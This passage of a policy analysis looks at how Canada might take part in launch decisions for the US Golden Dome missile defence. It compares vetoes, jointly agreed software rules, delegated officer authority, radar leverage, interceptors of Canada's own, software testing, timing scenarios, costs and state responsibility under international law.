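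This right is hard to obtain because using it could endanger the stronger partner's cities. Suppose a cruise missile is crossing Ontario towards Detroit, and a fighter can destroy it only over Windsor. If a Canadian officer stops the shot to protect people there, the missile may hit Detroit. The United States is unlikely to accept that. It might accept a narrower right, such as one covering interceptions of objects that threaten only Canada, or of unidentified objects that are not heading for a city.

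### Rules written together and applied by machine

The two governments can also agree in advance on the rules that software will apply. NORAD set a precedent for this before it had much automation. In 1959, according to NORAD's history of that year, it adopted a provision that hostile aircraft over Canada could be engaged only under rules the Canadian government set for its own military aircraft or rules the NORAD commander set with both governments' approval.

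A modern version could specify the zones where the system may fire, the evidence it needs, the towns where it should avoid dropping debris, and the weight it gives each city. The ally would then influence every engagement, including those too fast for any officer to intervene. But the ally has to foresee the situations that matter, and a rule that seemed sensible when agreed may lead the system to treat a damaged airliner as a threat.

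The ally also needs assurance that its partner will not change the rules alone. One method is to apply the two-key principle to the settings, so that the system would load new rules only if both governments had signed them digitally, and would otherwise keep using the last agreed set. Canada could then take three weeks to sign without delaying any interceptions. In a real crisis, though, the United States would want a way to change the rules alone, and if it had one, Canada would again be relying on a promise. A record of every change, sent automatically to both countries, would at least show whether the United States had kept that promise.

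### Officers with real authority in the command post

An allied officer in the command post can take part in the decision without calling anyone if his government and the stronger partner have both given him engagement authority beforehand; without that authority, he is only a liaison officer.

In Lackenbauer (2020), *Defence Against Help*, the historian Richard Goette says early cooperation gave Canada's air force a "seat at the console". It got a share in operations and kept command of its own forces. In December 1965, NORAD considered extending this to its backup control sites, because they might have to direct both countries' units if the main centres failed. It asked five regional commanders whether to staff the sites jointly. NORAD/CONAD lists ten sites that might have needed Canadian officers and two in Canada that might have needed Americans. The planners doubted they could get the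 extra posts.

Staffing is still a practical limit. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post always occupied takes at least four people working 40 hours each, or about six allowing for leave and training. If Canada wanted an officer with authority in each of the three operations centres for Golden Dome, it would need about 18 trained people. The officer's authority could also fail when it is needed, if the officer hesitates to act without consulting ministers or if the Americans send the order through a purely American headquarters.

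### Conditions on territory and sensors

A country that provides land or radar data can attach conditions. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, which opposes joining Golden Dome, argues that the system could not reliably track missiles from Russia or China without Canada's territory and over-the-horizon radars. If so, Canada could demand something in return. Canada has done this before. In the 1955 agreement on a line of northern radars, the United States explicitly acknowledged Canada's sovereignty over land in the Far North for the first time, Lackenbauer writes.

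The claim that Golden Dome needs Canadian radars is much stronger for cruise missiles than for ballistic ones, which American satellites and radars can track without Canadian help. Tom Karako, a missile defence specialist at CSIS, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on National Defence that, even for cruise missiles, over-the-horizon radars may not track well enough to aim a weapon, though they can help point other sensors at the target. Fergusson suggested to the same committee that Canada build on equipment the Americans lack, such as Canada's RADARSAT satellites, which could be developed to track moving aircraft.

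An ally's conditions are most useful if it sets them before the system is built. A Canadian threat to withhold radar data during an attack would not be credible, because carrying it out would blind Canada's own air defence. Pearson was right that Canada could end its nuclear agreement with a letter, but withdrawing a radar from a network on which Canada's own defence depends would be much harder today.

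### Interceptors of its own

An ally that owns interceptors can decide when to fire them, where to put them and which places to protect. This is the fullest control on this list, but it applies only within the interceptors' range. If a battery can protect about 2,800 square km from ballistic missiles (a circle 30 km in radius), Canada would need some 3,500 batteries to cover its territory. A Patriot battery with its missiles costs more than $1 billion. Canada could therefore protect only a few places, and Rivard Piché told the committee that, as far as she knew, the government had not yet made a list of its critical infrastructure.

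Even Canadian interceptors would depend partly on the United States for warning, spare parts and probably software. Rivard Piché writes in the Network for Strategic Analysis' collection that any sovereign Canadian system would inevitably be intertwined with American defences.

The political scientist Nils Ørvik gave a different reason for a small state to arm itself. In the early 1970s he argued that it should look capable enough that its large neighbour does not move in to defend it, which he called "defence against help". Bélanger thinks joint command of missile defence would strengthen Canada's ability to do this. Lackenbauer considers the idea out of date and thinks Canada should contribute for the influence and protection it gets from the partnership. A few batteries around Canadian bases would give the United States less reason to defend those bases without asking, but would hardly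 affect what it does with its own interceptors.

### Access to the software and its tests

Access to the software lets the ally find out what it has agreed to. The weights that determine which city gets an interceptor may matter more than anything an officer does during an attack. A Canadian team could simulate the same attack 1,000 times against Seattle and 1,000 times against Vancouver, and count how often the software assigns each city an interceptor. If it protects Seattle in 900 runs and Vancouver in 500, Canada can raise a specific complaint. Reading the code would probably not reveal this difference, particularly if the software includes trained AI models.

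The ally needs the right to choose its own test scenarios, because the owner may leave out unfavourable results. It also needs to repeat the tests after each update. Testing does not give the ally a part in the decision if the version in service is newer than the one it tested, or if it cannot require fixes for the problems it finds.

The United States has been reluctant to share such software even with its closest allies. Britain helped pay for the development of the F-35 fighter and threatened to pull out over access to its technology, but in 2009 an American official said no partner would receive the aircraft's source code. The United States planned to make software changes for its partners at a facility it controlled. A right to run tests without seeing the code might be easier to negotiate, and it would be nearly as useful to an ally that mainly wants to know how the system behaves.

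### Four proposals for Canada

Bélanger's proposal comes closest to requiring both countries' consent. He would move command of missile defence from Northern Command to NORAD, so that any interception over Canadian territory would require "a Canadian key", as with American nuclear weapons in allied countries during the Cold War. Canada and the United States would also agree on how to use and interpret the sensor data. His other main condition is access to the system's algorithm, which would help Canada only if Canada could also run its own tests.

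The Cold War comparison is weaker than it looks. British crews operated the Thors and Canadian crews operated the Bomarcs, so each ally could physically refuse to launch. Americans operate the interceptors in Alaska and California, so a Canadian key would work only if the United States built one into its own system. The meaning of "over Canadian territory" is also unclear for a missile in space, where no country has sovereignty. A key that covered every missile passing above Canada could block the defence of Chicago, while one that covered only Canadian airspace would not apply to interceptions in mid-flight.

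Fergusson proposes making NORAD the single command authority for the continent's air and missile defence, which would put Canadian officers in the chain of command for every kind of missile. He accepts that the United States might refuse, especially if Canada contributes nothing meaningful. A Canadian serving under an American commander would probably share in the planning and sometimes hold the authority to fire, but could not veto a launch that the commander had ordered. Fergusson also told the committee that Canada could not realistically fund and build what it needs to join by 2030, because the defence department already has too much to do.

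In Modern Diplomacy, Kim proposes that Canada take part only in sensors, data and command, and only if NORAD has a clear system of joint command. Canada would stay out of space-based interceptors but acquire a small number of its own interceptors to protect critical points. Kim fears that otherwise Canada would supply surveillance and bases while engagement authority moved to an American command. His plan is cheaper than full membership and avoids the most controversial weapons. But Canada would be giving the Americans what they most want from it, so it would need to secure the command agreement first. Kim cites American missile defence in Europe as a good precedent because the host countries kept a voice. They kept one in planning, but the Polish and Romanian agreements give the United States exclusive command over firing.

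Meyer, by contrast, would have Canada stay out of Golden Dome and keep to the existing plans for modernising NORAD. If he is right that the system will not work, a share in its launch decisions has little value, and Canada would save a great deal of money. But his proposal would give Canada no part in the decisions that the United States already makes alone. Canada's refusal in 2005 left it supplying warnings for a defence it could not influence, and another refusal would probably have the same result.

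### Three attacks

We can test the options on the kinds of attack discussed in earlier sections, using the available times calculated there. Suppose an allied officer at the console with full authority needs one minute to decide, and reaching the head of government takes ten minutes.

Suppose a cruise missile is flying over the Arctic at 300 metres per second. If radar detects it 1,080 km from its target, the defenders have an hour's warning. Even if a fighter needs 40 minutes to reach and identify the missile, there is time to call the prime minister. If radar first detects it at 150 km, the missile arrives in just over eight minutes, and only an officer on the spot can give consent. A large raid would leave too little time for separate decisions, so the officer might approve fire on a whole group.

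Defenders have 10 to 15 minutes to track a ballistic missile in mid-flight from North Korea to Boston and decide how to respond. If tracking and assessment take six minutes, four to nine remain. A Canadian officer beside the American one could consent to each interceptor launch, but a call to Ottawa would use up the remaining time. The officer would therefore need authority delegated in advance, and Canada would make its political decision beforehand, in the instructions it gave her.

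In a boost-phase interception of a solid-fuel missile, the defence may have no time to spare even if it fires as soon as it has a track, so neither a second key nor a right to stop can work at the moment of launch. The two governments could still require joint consent to switch on the automatic mode, perhaps for 12 hours at a time and only against launches from a named area. Canada and the United States probably handled nuclear air defence in a similar way, with one decision to release the weapons and no separate decision for each shot.

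| | Cruise missile over the Arctic | Ballistic missile in mid-flight | Boost-phase interception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to each launch | Feasible, if detection is early | Feasible for a few missiles, by an officer on the spot | Not feasible |
| Right to stop a launch | Feasible | Feasible, but useful only with independent evidence | Not feasible |
| Joint rules applied by machine | Needed for large raids | Needed for priorities and large raids | The main form of control |
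| Allied officers with authority | Exists in NORAD | Needs a change in American command | Only for switching the system on or off |
| Conditions on territory and sensors | Strong, because the radars and airfields are in Canada | Weak | Very weak |
| The ally's own interceptors | Useful near defended places | Only with a long-range type that Canada does not have | Impractical for Canada |
| Access to software and tests | Useful | Very useful | Essential, because nobody can correct a rule during the attack |

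Canada's influence is already greatest in cruise missile defence, so its first task is to keep authority over that defence in NORAD. For ballistic missile defence, a Canadian officer with engagement authority and a jointly agreed list of places to defend seem more achievable than a veto. If the United States builds interceptors in orbit, Canada would gain more from a say in when they may fire automatically than from a part in approving each launch.

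### What a share in the decision costs

The six officers for one console would cost far less than a battery, and less still than joining Golden Dome, for which Trump first asked $61 billion. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives gives a later figure of $71 billion. Coates, the former NORAD deputy commander, told the committee that Canada should immediately declare its support for taking part in the existing ground-based defence against ballistic missiles. Joining that system might be cheaper than joining Golden Dome, but the United States would probably still expect a contribution before it shared any authority.

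A government that can stop a launch is also answerable for the result. If a Canadian officer refuses and a missile hits Seattle, Canadians and Americans will both ask why. If she consents and debris kills people in Manitoba, Canadian ministers can't say it was an American decision. The nuclear agreement of 1963 had a similar effect on a smaller scale. In June 1964 about 90 protesters blocked the main gate at La Macaza, and the Canadian police kept files on people who demonstrated there. Some ministers may quietly prefer that the United States decide and only inform them.

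Legal responsibility is harder to predict. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted articles on when states are responsible for breaking international law. Courts often rely on them, although they are not a treaty. A lawful interception in self-defence raises no problem, but the articles matter if the defenders act unlawfully, which could include shooting down an airliner or destroying another country's satellite rocket by mistake.

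Under Article 16, a state that helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also have been wrongful had the helper done it. According to the commission's commentary, the helper must also intend to facilitate the act, although lawyers disagree about how strict this requirement is. If Canada passes on a radar track in good faith and an American battery mistakes an airliner for a missile, Article 16 probably does not apply. It would be more likely to apply if Canada knew that the system repeatedly labelled airliners as threats and kept supplying the tracks.

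Under Article 47, when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, the injured state may hold each of them responsible but can't recover more in total than the damage it suffered. The article does not by itself make a state responsible, so someone must first show that the act was Canada's as well as America's. That would be easier if a Canadian officer had turned one of two keys, or if both countries had acted through a joint command such as NORAD. Compensation for a single accident would be modest by military standards. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians who died on Iran Air 655, without admitting legal responsibility.

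An ally therefore can't avoid legal risk by staying out of the launch decision, since Article 16 could apply to a country that only supplies data. Access to the software could even increase the risk, because an ally that finds a dangerous rule while testing the software can no longer claim ignorance. It would have to get the rule changed or stop supplying the data the rule depends on. The two governments could agree beforehand how to share any compensation, but that would not bind the country whose airliner they had shot down.
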